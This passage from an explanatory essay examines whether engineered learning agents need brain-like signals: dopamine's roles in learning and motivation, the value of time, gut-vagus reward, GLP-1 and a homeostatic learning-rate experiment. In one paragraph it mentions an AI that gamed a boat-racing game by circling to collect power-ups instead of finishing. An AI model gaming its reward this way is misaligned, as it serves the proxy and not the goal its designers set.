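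A robot with two gauges, one fixed detector and three learned predictors would exchange about twelve numbers at each moment, far less traffic than runs between a monkey's amygdala and its cortex. The robot's internal state could enter the learner at a single point, and training would determine how far it spread from there. But this list of signals is a minimum, because it covers only the demands it was derived from. A general learner might need other signals, perhaps one that changes how quickly it learns, and only building such agents can show whether the list is enough.

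### Assuming reward in order to derive it

Keramati and Gutkin point out a circularity in theories of learning, in which animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek. Their own account avoids this by starting from physiological stability, which researchers can observe. But they still assume that the animal achieves stability by learning from a reward signal, and some rival theories have no such signal.

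In Karl Friston's free energy theory, an organism acts to avoid states that would be surprising for its species. Surprise is defined as *−ln p*, where *p* is the probability of finding the organism in that state. Keramati and Gutkin show that if *p* is proportional to *e^(−D)*, surprise equals the drive *D* plus a constant. The organism can then reduce surprise directly, without using reward. In the theory of predictive homeostasis, or allostasis, an expected demand shifts the set point in advance, and the deviation from that set point controls behaviour, also without reward.

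Settling-point theories also do without a set point. They explain a steady body weight as a balance of opposing influences, as a lake's level stays steady when inflow matches outflow. Keramati and Gutkin reply that anyone can redescribe such a system as one that minimises some quantity like *D*. This is mathematically fair, but no part of the lake calculates *D*, and an engineer copying the lake would not need to build a part that did.

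The other derivations depend on reward to different degrees. The argument for discounting depends on it entirely. The matching proof doesn't use it, and holds for any agent that should approach water only when thirsty. Simon's case for interrupts relies on deadlines. He also thought that learning requires knowledge of results but not reward, and that reward mainly affects what the agent pays attention to. The problem of connecting a fixed rule to learned concepts arises whether the rule produces a reward or a cost. The reward signal therefore has the weakest support of any item in the table, although an agent that starts out ignorant still needs some way to learn which actions serve its needs.

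The formula for *D* also assumes that every drive corresponds to a quantity with a set point. Keramati and Gutkin concede that their theory doesn't yet cover social rewards or novelty. Some social needs may fit it, though. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues of hypothalamic circuits that appear to regulate social contact much as other circuits regulate bodily needs. It is harder to say what set point the desire for a colleague's respect would have.

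## A case worked through: dopamine in both learning and motivation

In mammals, learning and motivation both seem to depend on dopamine, a chemical that midbrain neurons release in the striatum and elsewhere. Animals short of dopamine learn poorly from many rewards, move slowly and avoid effort. Because the same molecule has a part in both functions, this looks like the hardest overlap for an engineer to undo, although a robot could use one signal to train the learner and another to set how hard it works. Whether an engineered learner needs what dopamine provides should be judged separately for three features: the molecule, the information it carries and the variety of cells that release it.

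### The teaching signal

In the standard account, dopamine carries a reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learner then moves its expectation part of the way towards what happened:

*new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × error*

In this example, a monkey hears a bell and gets juice worth 8 units. On the third trial, the experimenter withholds the juice. The learning rate is 0.5.

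| Trial | Expected | Received | Error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | +8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | +4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | −6 | 3 |

On the second trial, the same juice produces half the error because the monkey half expected it. On the third trial, the error is negative even though nothing unpleasant happened.

A fuller version of the rule applies at every moment of the trial, and not only when the juice is due:

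*error = reward + new forecast − old forecast*

After long training, the error has moved from the juice to the bell. The bell raises the forecast from 0 to 8, an error of +8. When the juice arrives, the reward of 8 cancels the fall in the forecast from 8 to 0, so the error is zero.

Dopamine neurons behave in much this way. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006) describes Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys, in which unexpected juice set off bursts in 60 to 80 per cent of dopamine neurons. After repeated pairings, the bursts came at the cue instead of the juice. A fall in dopamine corresponds to the negative error. *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning* (Huang, Crochet and colleagues, 2024) reports on thirsty mice trained to lick a spout when something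 moved one of their whiskers. Dopamine rose quickly in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, when a lick earned a drink. It fell when a lick earned nothing, especially if the mouse had reason to expect a drink.

### One chemical at two moments

These recordings don't show that dopamine causes learning or affects effort. Joshua Berke's laboratory, then at the University of Michigan, tested both in rats. When a light came on, the rat could start a trial by putting its nose in a hole. After a sound, it chose the hole to the left or the right, and a click signalled a sugar pellet if it had won one. Each side had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of yielding a pellet, and these chances changed without warning. The rats gradually learned to favour the better side. They were also more motivated when pellets had been coming often, starting trials sooner.

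The researchers had altered the rats so that blue light made their dopamine neurons fire. They gave a half-second burst of the light on a random 30 per cent of trials, and the effect depended on its timing.

1. A burst as the rat entered the left or right hole made it more likely to repeat that choice on the next trial, whether or not it had won a pellet. It did not make the rat start the next trial sooner.
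2. A burst as the starting light came on made rats that were doing something else start sooner. The median delay fell from 2.64 seconds to 2.16. The burst did not make them more likely to repeat a choice.

The rats in the second case were more likely to set off, but they didn't run any faster. (Rats already waiting at the hole started slightly later, apparently because the burst made some of them look around.) Since the effect appeared within a second or two on the same trial, it can't be a slow result of learning. The experiment is strong evidence that dopamine is involved in both learning and motivation.

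The laboratory also measured natural dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Of 19 chemicals sampled every minute, dopamine was by far the most closely correlated with how often the rats had been getting pellets, although this accounted for only about 15 per cent of its variation. Faster measurements showed dopamine rising during a trial as the rat got closer to a pellet. In all six rats, this rise matched a running forecast of reward better than it matched the prediction error.

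Berke's group concluded that the level of dopamine represents the forecast of reward, while a sudden change in the level represents the error in that forecast. If the level jumps from 2 to 6, a circuit that sets effort can use the 6 and a circuit that learns can use the rise of 4. On this account, it is less strange that motivation and learning share a chemical, because the change can be calculated from the level over time.

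### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Removing dopamine altogether is a harsher test. Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington bred mice whose dopamine neurons lack an enzyme needed to make it. The mice seem normal at birth but eat and move less and less and die at about three weeks, according to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*. L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, keeps them alive. Restoring dopamine in the striatum to a tenth of its normal level is enough for normal eating. A dose wears off within hours, so researchers can test the same mouse with and without dopamine.

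Mice without dopamine can still tell good things from bad. *Reward without Dopamine* (Cannon and Palmiter, 2003) found that they preferred sweet solutions, and *Morphine reward in dopamine deficient mice* describes mice that came to prefer a place where they had received morphine. They can also learn where food is. In an earlier experiment that Robinson and colleagues describe, mice without dopamine received caffeine to get them moving and explored a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. They chose arms at random and ate whatever they found. Once they had L-dopa, they headed for the correct arm on the first day, so they must have learned its location earlier, without dopamine. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary on that experiment, concludes that dopamine is necessary for "wanting" a reward but not for liking it or learning about it.

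Raising dopamine gives a similar result. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with 70 per cent more dopamine than usual between their neurons. They set off down a runway towards a sweet reward sooner and paused less on the way, but their faces showed no extra pleasure at the taste.

The result was different when Robinson and colleagues gave dopamine-deficient mice a choice of two levers, only one of which delivered food. Over 12 daily sessions, five mice on L-dopa came to prefer the working lever, while five on caffeine did not. When the caffeine group then received L-dopa, it still had to learn which lever worked, but it learned somewhat faster than the first group. Other mice learned the task normally after a virus was used to restore dopamine mainly in the upper striatum, and they worked as hard as ordinary mice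 when a pellet required many presses.

The mice on caffeine may have failed to learn about the lever because they lacked motivation. After a press, they often wandered around and found the pellet much later, apparently by accident. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the gap may have been too long for the mice to connect the press with the food. The results therefore don't establish that dopamine is necessary for learning about levers but not about mazes. A robot could have the same problem even if its circuits for learning and motivation were completely separate, because it would learn very little about which actions earn rewards if it never collected them.

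Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same mice. *Dopamine, behavior, and addiction* presents them as the main evidence that dopamine drives learning, since they starve without ever learning to seek food. The maze result is hard to fit into that account, but the caffeine complicates the result. Caffeine blocks receptors that are plentiful on some of the striatal cells that dopamine acts on, so it may replace part of dopamine's effect, though it could hardly reproduce a well-timed burst. *Updating dopamine reward signals* cites better evidence for a role in learning, from mice whose dopamine neurons can't burst properly. These mice learn badly about places, mazes and levers, and difficulty performing the tasks doesn't explain why.

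Together, the experiments support a role for dopamine in both learning and motivation. They also show that an animal can learn at least some things about reward with almost no dopamine in its brain, which is hard to explain if reward learning itself requires dopamine.

### How fast should a rat press?

The next question is whether any agent would need a link between reward and effort. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, derive one from the observation that a rat chooses how quickly to act as well as what to do. Acting quickly takes more effort. Acting slowly delays every later reward, so it has a price as well, which depends on how much the rat's time is worth. If the rat takes *t* seconds over an action, then

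*total cost = C/t + R × t*

Here *C* sets how expensive speed is, and *R* is the average reward the rat earns per second after subtracting its effort. The first term falls as the rat slows down and the second rises. The total is lowest when a tiny change in *t* makes no difference to it, which means that *−C/t² + R = 0*, and so

*best t = √(C/R)*

With *C* at 4 and *R* at 1, the best delay is 2 seconds. If *R* rises to 4, the best delay falls to 1 second. The rat then pays 4 in effort and 4 in missed reward. Had it kept to 2 seconds, it would have paid 2 in effort and 8 in missed reward. (Niv and colleagues describe the best delay as inversely proportional to the reward rate. With this cost formula it is inversely proportional to the square root.)

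The value of *R* depends on the rat's own behaviour, but the numbers are consistent. If each press delivers a pellet worth 4 to the rat, pressing every 2 seconds leaves 4 − 2 = 2 units per press, or 1 per second. If hunger doubles the pellet's value to 8, pressing every second leaves 8 − 4 = 4 units per second. So a pellet worth twice as much makes the rat's time worth four times as much, and the rat should press twice as fast.

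This explains why hungry rats do everything faster, including grooming and pressing a lever for water, which otherwise looks wasteful. A hungry rat gives up more with each second of grooming because it could have used that second to earn food. A later review, *Cost, Benefit, Tonic, Phasic* (Niv, 2007), distinguishes how a need directs an animal towards particular outcomes from how it speeds up every action. The speeding up requires only one number, the same for all actions, and Niv proposes that the slowly changing background level of dopamine supplies it.

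The derivation also applies to machines. A delivery robot whose motors waste more energy at high speed should speed up when parcels are common and slow down when they are rare, so it needs some information about reward to set its speed. A chess program playing without a clock doesn't need this information to set its pace, and a robot that can simulate its whole day might work out the best speed without storing an average. The derivation does not require the average reward and the prediction error to share a channel, so software can store them as two separate variables.

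### Why one chemical might serve for both

Niv points out that a brain could get the average reward with almost no extra computation by averaging the prediction errors. In the example of the bell and the juice, the errors at the bell and at the juice are 0 and 8 on an early trial, 4 and 4 halfway through training, and 8 and 0 after training. They always add up to 8, the value of the juice. So if dopamine lingers and accumulates, its background level could track the reward rate without an extra circuit.

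The sum is correct only if the forecast is zero before each bell. An animal that already expected the next few bells would have smaller errors, and their average would be lower than the reward rate. *Safety out of control* makes the same argument about averaging but notes evidence that the brain controls background dopamine somewhat separately from the bursts. If so, the shortcut can't be the whole explanation.

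It is also uncertain whether background dopamine represents the value of time. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment by Beierholm and colleagues in which people responded faster when they had recently been earning more, and L-dopa strengthened this link. *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales*, a 2026 review, adds that people with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine neurons, behave as if they undervalued their time.

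*Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) provides evidence against Niv's model. Healthy volunteers performed two tasks after taking L-dopa or a placebo. Squeezing harder saved time in the first task, while in the second it earned more reward but saved no time. Niv's model predicts that L-dopa should affect force in the first task, but the drug increased force only in the second. Dopamine may therefore change how much effort a reward seems worth, rather than how valuable time seems.

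Studies of effort fit that possibility. According to *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, rats with reduced dopamine stop pressing a lever for food they prefer and eat freely available plain chow instead, though they still like the preferred food. However, *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?* reports that the dopamine released at a cue depends strongly on the size of the coming reward and only weakly on the work required, so it looks more like a signal about *R* in the formula than about *C*.

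These results bear on what dopamine does in rats and people, but they don't affect the derivation. An agent that is penalized for acting faster needs to know what its time is worth, even if dopamine represents something else.

### When release and firing disagree

If dopamine bursts and the background dopamine level had separate controls, learning and motivation would overlap less than their shared use of dopamine suggests. In *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation* (2019), Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues looked for separate controls using the left-or-right task from Berke's laboratory. They recorded the firing of dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, where many of those cells send their fibres.

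Cues that promised a reward increased both firing and release. Release also rose and fell with the rat's expectation of reward, but firing did not. Mohebi and colleagues suggest that bursts of firing broadcast a signal for learning, while local control in the accumbens adjusts dopamine for motivation. This is possible because neighbouring cells can stimulate the tip of a dopamine fibre to release dopamine even when the cell body, several millimetres away, is quiet.

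On this reading, the brain already separates much of dopamine's role in learning from its role in motivation. But the receiving cells must still tell the two signals apart, because both arrive as dopamine. Berke has suggested that nearby cells that release acetylcholine may do this by pausing briefly when a change in dopamine should drive learning. An engineered learner with separate channels for learning and motivation would not need this pause.

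Kim, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Dopamine Signals across Timescales*, dispute the separation. They moved mice through a virtual corridor towards a reward and sometimes teleported them forward or changed their speed. A forecast of reward and an error in that forecast should respond differently to these changes, and the slow climb in dopamine behaved like an error. The climb appeared in the firing of the cells as well as in the release. An error can climb steadily if the animal's forecast keeps improving as it sees the reward getting closer.

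The two groups used different tasks, and each could be right about its own. The disagreement matters for neuroscience because, if Kim and colleagues are right in general, a single error signal explains much of what Berke's group attributed to a separate motivational signal. It matters less to an engineer, because a machine can calculate the forecast and the error separately from the same experience, whether the brain sends one signal or two.

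### Disorder or division of labour

Many dopamine neurons don't fit the account given so far, in which they all carry the same single-number teaching signal. In *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons*, Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019) had mice run along a virtual corridor with towers on both sides and turn towards the side that had more. During the run, the activity of some dopamine neurons varied with the mouse's position, others with its movements, and others with the towers or with how recent trials had gone. Most of the neurons responded similarly to the reward.

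The variety could be noise. Midbrain cells receive inputs from all over the brain, and some irrelevant activity may affect their firing. Only the similar response at the end would then be signal, and there would have been little selection pressure to remove the rest.

*A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity* (Lee, Sagiv and colleagues, 2024) offers a more orderly explanation. In this model, each dopamine neuron calculates the error for one feature of the situation, and these errors add up to the ordinary prediction error. Say a mouse's forecast of 6 consists of 4 from its position and 2 from the towers, and a moment later the parts are 5 and 1. The position neuron signals +1 and the tower neuron signals −1, so the total error is zero. A researcher recording only one of these neurons would see activity that seemed unrelated to an error. All the neurons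 receive the reward itself, which is why they respond alike when it arrives.

This explains the variety without requiring the brain to learn more than one thing, because all the parts contribute to a single forecast of reward. An engineer could add the parts together in one place and send out the total.

Some dopamine seems to act as a teaching signal that doesn't track reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. The signal there reflected how unexpected the mouse's movement was given the sound, not how much reward followed. If a mouse has gone right after a high tone one time in five, going right is a surprise of 0.8, which falls to 0.1 once it goes right nine times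 in ten.

Artificially adding dopamine in this region strengthened the link between a sound and the movement that followed it, so the signal does drive learning. By itself, it would only make the mouse repeat whatever it had been doing, whether or not that was correct. Combined with a reward prediction error that first picks out good actions, it can turn them into stable habits. This is the best evidence here that mammals use at least two kinds of dopamine teaching signal. Palmiter's laboratory had already found that dopamine's effect on learning depends on where in the striatum it is present. Mice with dopamine only in the lower striatum learned to respond to a cue for food, but mice with it only in the upper striatum did not until they had practised working for rewards with the cue.

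According to Asterisk, flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each can respond to its own combination of the fly's needs, with some input from outside. Byrnes's theory predicts something like this, because each learned predictor of an innate reaction needs its own correction. A single number couldn't correct them all. For example, if an animal's forecast of a racing heart is too high by 1 and its forecast of salivating is too low by 1, the average error is zero and neither forecast improves.

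The fly's many kinds of dopamine neuron fit the theory but don't prove it for mammals. The action errors in the mouse don't quite match the theory, since turning right after a tone is not an innate reaction. Chen and Macosko describe the Steering Subsystem as a "high-dimensional" reward function, with a long list of things that an animal likes and dislikes. But a function with many inputs can have a single output. They also describe the subsystem as an arbiter that turns these pressures into a common currency, which could be one number.

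A more radical interpretation is that dopamine may not signal prediction errors at all. *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance* attributes dopamine activity in the ventral tegmental area to changes in how vigorously mice move as they learn. Movement does complicate recordings of dopamine, as it does recordings of thirst. But the rats in Berke's laboratory were more likely to repeat a choice seconds after an artificial burst of dopamine had ended, which an effect on vigour alone doesn't explain. And in the tail of the mouse striatum, movement-related dopamine is also a teaching signal, so a link with movement doesn't rule out a role in learning.

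### Three verdicts

Dopamine probably serves both learning and motivation because of a limit that machines don't have. A brain has to grow and feed every fibre, so it can save a lot of energy and material by sending related messages through the same cells. Averaging the learning errors might even produce the motivation signal without a separate source. The sharing could also be an accident that both functions later came to depend on. The evidence doesn't separate these two possibilities well, but in either case an engineer could use two channels. Overturning this conclusion would require comparing two agents with the same information and equally careful tuning, one with separate channels and one that must get both its effort and its learning from a single number. If the second agent regularly learned better in new situations, the coupling would have a benefit that the derivation misses.

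The *shared information* is necessary, but a designer can provide it in more than one way. If acting faster takes more effort, an agent has to set its pace by what its time is worth, which it learns from its rewards. Adjusting its pace this way helps, but how much is less certain. In the rat example, an agent fixed at the 2-second pace would earn 3 units per second when pellets are worth 8, instead of the 4 it could earn at the 1-second pace. An agent fixed at the 1-second pace would earn nothing when pellets are worth 4. The losses may be smaller in real tasks. If agents with one well-chosen speed did almost as well across a wide range of work, an engineer could drop the link and lose little.

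Whether a learner needs *many signals* depends on what it forecasts. A learner that forecasts only total reward can manage with one error, and if the model of Lee and colleagues is right, the variety among a mouse's dopamine neurons is an optional way of dividing that error up. A learner that forecasts several different things needs a separate error for each, whatever carries it. Greenstreet and colleagues' results suggest that mice do forecast several things, though the two signals they found are far fewer than the hundreds that Byrnes's theory allows for. The most telling experiment would force all the dopamine neurons in a mouse to follow their average activity from moment to moment while the mouse learned a series of hard tasks. This would keep each burst but remove the variety. If the mouse learned just as well, including its habits and fears, the variety would look much more like noise.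 No current method can control that many cells so precisely.

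## Deciding which jobs of the body a machine still needs done

Some signals that control dopamine come from outside the head. The vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem to the gut and other organs, carries signals about what an animal has eaten. Hormones reach the brain through the blood, and the immune system affects the brain when the animal is ill. A robot has none of these channels, but it may face some of the same problems. For each signal, an engineer has to work out what it does for the animal, whether the machine needs that done, and whether a sensor reading would do it equally well.

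### Reward from the gut

Animals learn to like food partly because of what happens after they swallow it. Scientific American's *A Nerve Pathway Links the Gut to the Brain's Pleasure Centers* describes a 1960s experiment in which Garvin Holman gave hungry rats two liquids. He paired one with food delivered directly into the stomach and the other with water, and the rats preferred the one paired with food. More recently, Ivan de Araujo's group found that mice prefer a bitter drink paired with sugar in the gut to a sweet drink without calories.

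In *A Neural Circuit for Gut-Induced Reward*, Han, Tellez and colleagues (2018) traced a nerve pathway that could produce this effect. They used light to activate the vagal neurons that serve the gut, without giving the mice any food.

1. The mice repeatedly poked their noses into a hole to turn the light on.
2. They came to prefer flavours and places that they had experienced together with the light.
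3. The light released dopamine from the substantia nigra, a midbrain region with many dopamine neurons.
4. The signal got there through the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem. Activating the fibres from that relay to the substantia nigra was rewarding too.

Only the neurons on the right side had these effects. Mount Sinai, where several of the researchers worked, reported that those on the left were associated with feeling full.

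The experiment shows that activity in a nerve from the gut is enough to reward a mouse, but not which events in the gut normally cause that activity. Gary Schwartz, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told Scientific American that the next step was to find out whether particular foods or the stretching of the stomach would activate the nerve. Still, a separated design would also have a detector connected to its reward system, and an engineer could put the detector anywhere, not just in the intestine.

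### Food pays off late

An animal does many other things while it digests a mouthful of food. Suppose an agent acts once a second and each second of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99. A reward of 10 that arrives after 48 seconds is worth about 6.2 at the time of the action, but the same reward after half an hour is worth almost nothing. Discounting delayed rewards less steeply would help, but the agent would still have to work out which of its 1,800 actions had led to the reward.

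Animals get around this with signals that stand in for the later benefit. Taste and smell provide an early estimate, and the gut provides a second signal soon afterwards. In *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Grove, Hakimi and colleagues measured the second signal in mice. When they put liquid food directly into the stomach, dopamine began to rise in part of the amygdala about 48 seconds later and stayed high for about nine minutes after the infusion ended.

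They then tested whether mice need dopamine neurons to learn from this signal. Each mouse had two flavoured drinks. Licking one sent glucose into its stomach, and licking the other sent water. Over six days, normal mice's preference for the flavour paired with glucose rose from 35 to 81 per cent. When the researchers silenced other mice's dopamine neurons during training, the preference rose only from 48 to 53 per cent, although these mice ate familiar food as usual.

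Artificial stimulation separated learning from motivation more clearly. Releasing dopamine in the front part of the amygdala 20 seconds after a mouse tasted a flavour made it prefer that flavour. The stimulation did not make the mouse eat more, and mice would not work to receive it. Releasing dopamine in the nucleus accumbens encouraged mice to keep eating or drinking but did not teach them to prefer a flavour. At least in this case, dopamine affects learning and motivation in different places, so an engineer who wanted to separate the two would have a biological example to follow.

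The gut signal can also teach only some things. Animals will learn to lick a flavoured liquid to get nutrients in the stomach, but not to press a lever for them. They will learn to prefer a place where they received nutrients only if they also tasted something there. Grove and colleagues suggest that the brain has a built-in connection between flavour and nutrients. This would be a sensible shortcut for working out causes, since almost everything that reaches the gut has come through the mouth. Han's mice did learn to poke their noses into a hole for the artificial signal, perhaps because the light acted at once, whereas nutrients take most of a minute.

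Learning to avoid poison needs a different solution because sickness can begin long after a meal. Carter (2025) describes how animals learn to avoid a new flavour even when illness follows much later. Nutrient learning in Grove's mice failed if the flavour and the infusion didn't overlap, and silencing dopamine neurons had no effect on learning about a toxin. The Transmitter's *‘It must be something I ate’ is hard-wired into the brain* describes recent work in which neurons that signal sickness reactivated the cells that had responded to the new flavour. The brain may therefore recall the earlier taste when the illness begins, though the researchers were still testing whether this reactivation causes the aversion.

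Delay also makes it harder to know when to stop. Armstrong and Kavouras report that dehydrated people drink their fill within 3 to 10 minutes, while their blood may take 15 to 50 minutes to return to normal. Someone who drank 200 millilitres a minute and waited for the blood to recover would swallow between 3 and 10 litres. Signals from the mouth and throat prevent this by reducing thirst before the blood recovers.

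Machines can have delayed outcomes too. A robot that grows tomatoes may wait ten weeks to learn whether it watered them properly. It could use soil moisture as an early stand-in, or learn a value function that forecasts the harvest from how the plants look. It could also keep a dated log of its actions, which is much more exact than reactivating a taste. But the log might contain 5,000 actions, only 60 of which were waterings. If the tomatoes have split from too much water, a rule that limits the search to those 60 does the same job as the brain's link between gut and flavour.

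A stand-in can also mislead the learner. Chen and Macosko compare people's appetite for refined sugar with an AI trained on a boat-racing game, which scored higher by circling to collect power-ups than by finishing the race. The gut gives animals some protection against this kind of error. In Grove's mice, the response of amygdala cells to a calorie-free sweetener faded within one session, while their response to sugar held steady. A machine would similarly need to check its early signals against the final outcome. The gut's signal is also a stand-in, so it offers no protection against high-calorie food that harms the animal in the long run.

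### What a mouse loses when its gut nerve is cut

*The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events* (Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues, 2026) found that cutting the gut branches of the vagus nerve in male mice affected much more than rewards that involve food, which suggests that the vagus does more than report on food. The researchers began their tests at least three weeks after cutting the nerve.

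| Test | Mice without the gut branches, compared with other mice |
|---|---|
| One lever press per sugar pellet | About as many presses and pellets |
| Five presses per pellet | Fewer presses, though they were as good at choosing the working lever |
| Price rises after each pellet | Fewer presses and pellets |
| Finding fatty food in a T-shaped maze | Fewer correct choices |
| A room where they had used a running wheel | No preference for the room, though they had run as much |
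| A room where they had received cocaine | No preference for the room |
| A room where they had received amphetamine | Weaker preference after a low dose, normal after a higher one |

The lever results look like a loss of motivation, since the mice knew which lever worked but would not work as hard. The maze and room results also suggest a problem with learning. Scott Kanoski's group had also found that cutting these branches impaired animals' memory for new objects and locations.

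The vagus seems to affect the dopamine system even when nothing in the gut has changed. In the mice with cut nerves, dopamine neurons fired more slowly and less often in bursts, and received weaker excitatory input. One explanation is that a steady signal from the gut keeps these neurons active enough to respond to rewards of every kind. Such a signal would carry no information about any particular reward, so an engineer could replace it with a constant.

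But the signal may also carry information. A well-fed animal has energy to spare for running, exploring and learning about things other than food, and the gut might adjust the dopamine system accordingly. In that case a machine would need an energy reading, which a battery gauge could provide, that could change its general readiness to work.

Onimus and colleagues acknowledge that the gut may adapt to the surgery, and that cutting a whole nerve doesn't distinguish between its many types of neuron. The operation also removes an input that the adult brain had developed to use. As with the loss of AgRP neurons in adulthood, the result is therefore weak evidence about an animal or machine that never had that input.

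Researchers also disagree about where in the brain the gut affects dopamine. Onimus and colleagues saw dopamine rise in the nucleus accumbens when they put fat and sugar into the stomach, and the rise disappeared after they cut the vagus nerve. Grove and colleagues found no such rise there and a large one in the amygdala. Studies also differ on which side of the vagus matters. Han's group linked only the right side to reward, while in Grove's mice cutting either side roughly halved the dopamine response, which was stronger in the left amygdala. These disagreements don't affect what an engineer should build, but they make it unwise to claim that the exact route is essential.

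### Hormones and the GLP-1 drugs

The gut also releases hormones, which act more slowly than nerves and reach many organs at once. They affect appetite, but some don't appear to be necessary for learning about food. *Learning of food preferences*, a 2021 review, reports that animals still learn which flavours come with nutrients when researchers block ghrelin, the hunger hormone, or CCK, a hormone the gut releases after a meal.

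Glucagon-like peptide-1, or GLP-1, is a harder case. The gut releases it after eating, and medicines that imitate it reduce appetite and help people lose weight. They also seem to reduce cravings for alcohol and other drugs. Chen and Macosko call the recent use of these medicines against addiction a clinical success, but give no trial figures. They point out that hundreds of cell populations in the Steering Subsystem have GLP-1 receptors, and that these cells affect how rewarding a drug is and how strongly an animal is drawn back to it. In the Learning Subsystem, receptors in the nucleus accumbens affect craving, and those in part of the hippocampus affect how places and cues prompt drug use.

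A drug that reaches every receptor can change two separate processes, so an effect on both hunger and craving wouldn't show that they are the same thing in the brain. Suppose heavy drinkers given a GLP-1 drug in a trial drink less than those given a placebo. The drug might have made alcohol less rewarding, made familiar bars less tempting, or made people feel too full or sick to drink. Ratings of craving would help narrow down the explanation, but they wouldn't identify the cells responsible. Even a very large effect would show only that the drug acts somewhere between need and action.

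Animal experiments can be more specific because researchers can put the drug in one place. *Gut microbes and food reward*, a 2022 review, describes injections of a drug that mimics GLP-1 into the nucleus accumbens or the ventral tegmental area, both parts of the dopamine system. The injections made animals eat less sugar and fat, and blocking the GLP-1 receptor had the opposite effect. So GLP-1 can act on reward areas directly, without first changing hunger in the hypothalamus, which makes its effects on reward and hunger look more separable.

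A single signal that enough has come in reduces the reward for getting more, weakens learned cues and makes the agent less willing to work. An engineer could produce all three effects in a robot by sending one number to both the reward function and the learner. But a fault in that number would disturb every drive that used it, which is a reason to prefer separate controls in a machine.

### Illness, faults and the immune system

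An ill animal should rest and avoid whatever made it ill, but its brain can't prompt either response until the immune system detects the infection. The vagus nerve carries some immune signals, but there is much less evidence about how they affect learning than there is for signals about food. Grove and colleagues injected mice with a substance from bacterial cell walls that provokes an immune response. The injection released dopamine towards the back of the amygdala, as did a salt that causes sickness. It didn't release dopamine at the front, where nutrients did. This suggests that signals of benefit and harm from the body take separate routes, but it doesn't show what the mice learned from the immune signal.

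Machines have faults that call for similar behaviour. If a robot's joint overheats whenever it drags a heavy crate, the robot should stop until the joint cools, and it should learn another way to move the crate. A temperature sensor and an error log would be enough for both. The robot needs a way to detect damage and connect it to what it was doing beforehand, but it doesn't need cells that hunt bacteria.

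Some signals from the body may have no counterpart in a machine. In 2011 John Cryan and his colleagues showed that a gut bacterium could reduce anxiety in mice, and that the effect disappeared when they cut the vagus nerve. This effect may help mice, but it's hard to think of a reason to let the contents of a robot's fuel tank affect how cautious it is.

### Whether a learner needs something to lose

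So far, each signal has looked replaceable. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio made a stronger claim for the body in 2019, and *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) restates and tests it. They argue that living things never process information neutrally, because a mistake can damage the body that does the processing. What an animal sees or hears has meaning because it affects the animal's survival. A machine with something comparable to lose might therefore have a better basis for judging its own behaviour and adapt better when the world changes.

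On this view, rewarding a robot for keeping a number called "health" high isn't enough. Man and colleagues complain that earlier machines regulated values that designers had merely labelled homeostatic, with no necessary link to whether the machine could keep working.

They tested the idea on a small neural network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example, stood in for its health. In the story behind the design, digits from 0 to 4 lower the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raise it. The network can "ingest" a digit or reject it.

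1. Every 100 images or so, the program notes which digit the network reports seeing.
2. If the answer is 5 or more, it considers raising the learning rate by a small step. Otherwise, it considers lowering it.
3. It simulates learning from the last 100 labelled images at the new rate and at the old one.
4. It adopts the new rate if that version classifies those images more accurately.

The researchers changed the task by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that, for example, every picture of a zero now counted as a nine. They compared the network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate wandered at random, and ran each version 20 times.

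With no swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate. The self-regulating network was only slightly worse with up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. The random version performed erratically. When calm and turbulent periods alternated, the self-regulating network had the best average accuracy, but it raised its learning rate in the turbulent periods and failed to lower it afterwards. The results were similar with pictures of clothing.

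The benefit appears to come from adjusting the learning rate to a changing task, not from being vulnerable. It vanished when the task stayed the same, and the network with a constant rate could not adjust. All three versions started at the same rate, and a higher constant rate might have handled rapid swaps much better, since the self-regulating network also moved to a higher one. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with standard optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the size of each change automatically. They argue that such methods rely on past information that goes out of date when the task changes.

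The published pseudocode has a further problem. Suppose the network mistakes a 3 for an 8. A 3 is supposed to lower the learning rate, but the program tests a higher rate and adopts it if it scores better. The true effect of the 3 never occurs, so the network's mistakes can't harm it in the way the theory requires. Its answers only determine whether the program tries a higher or a lower rate. Choosing the direction at random, then keeping whichever rate scored better, would probably work about as well.

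A fair test would give two networks the same method for choosing a learning rate and let misread digits cause real damage in only one of them. If the vulnerable network adapted better, that would support the theory. For now, the experiment better supports the more modest conclusion that a learner in a changing world benefits from a signal that controls how fast it learns. That signal is missing from the short list derived earlier.

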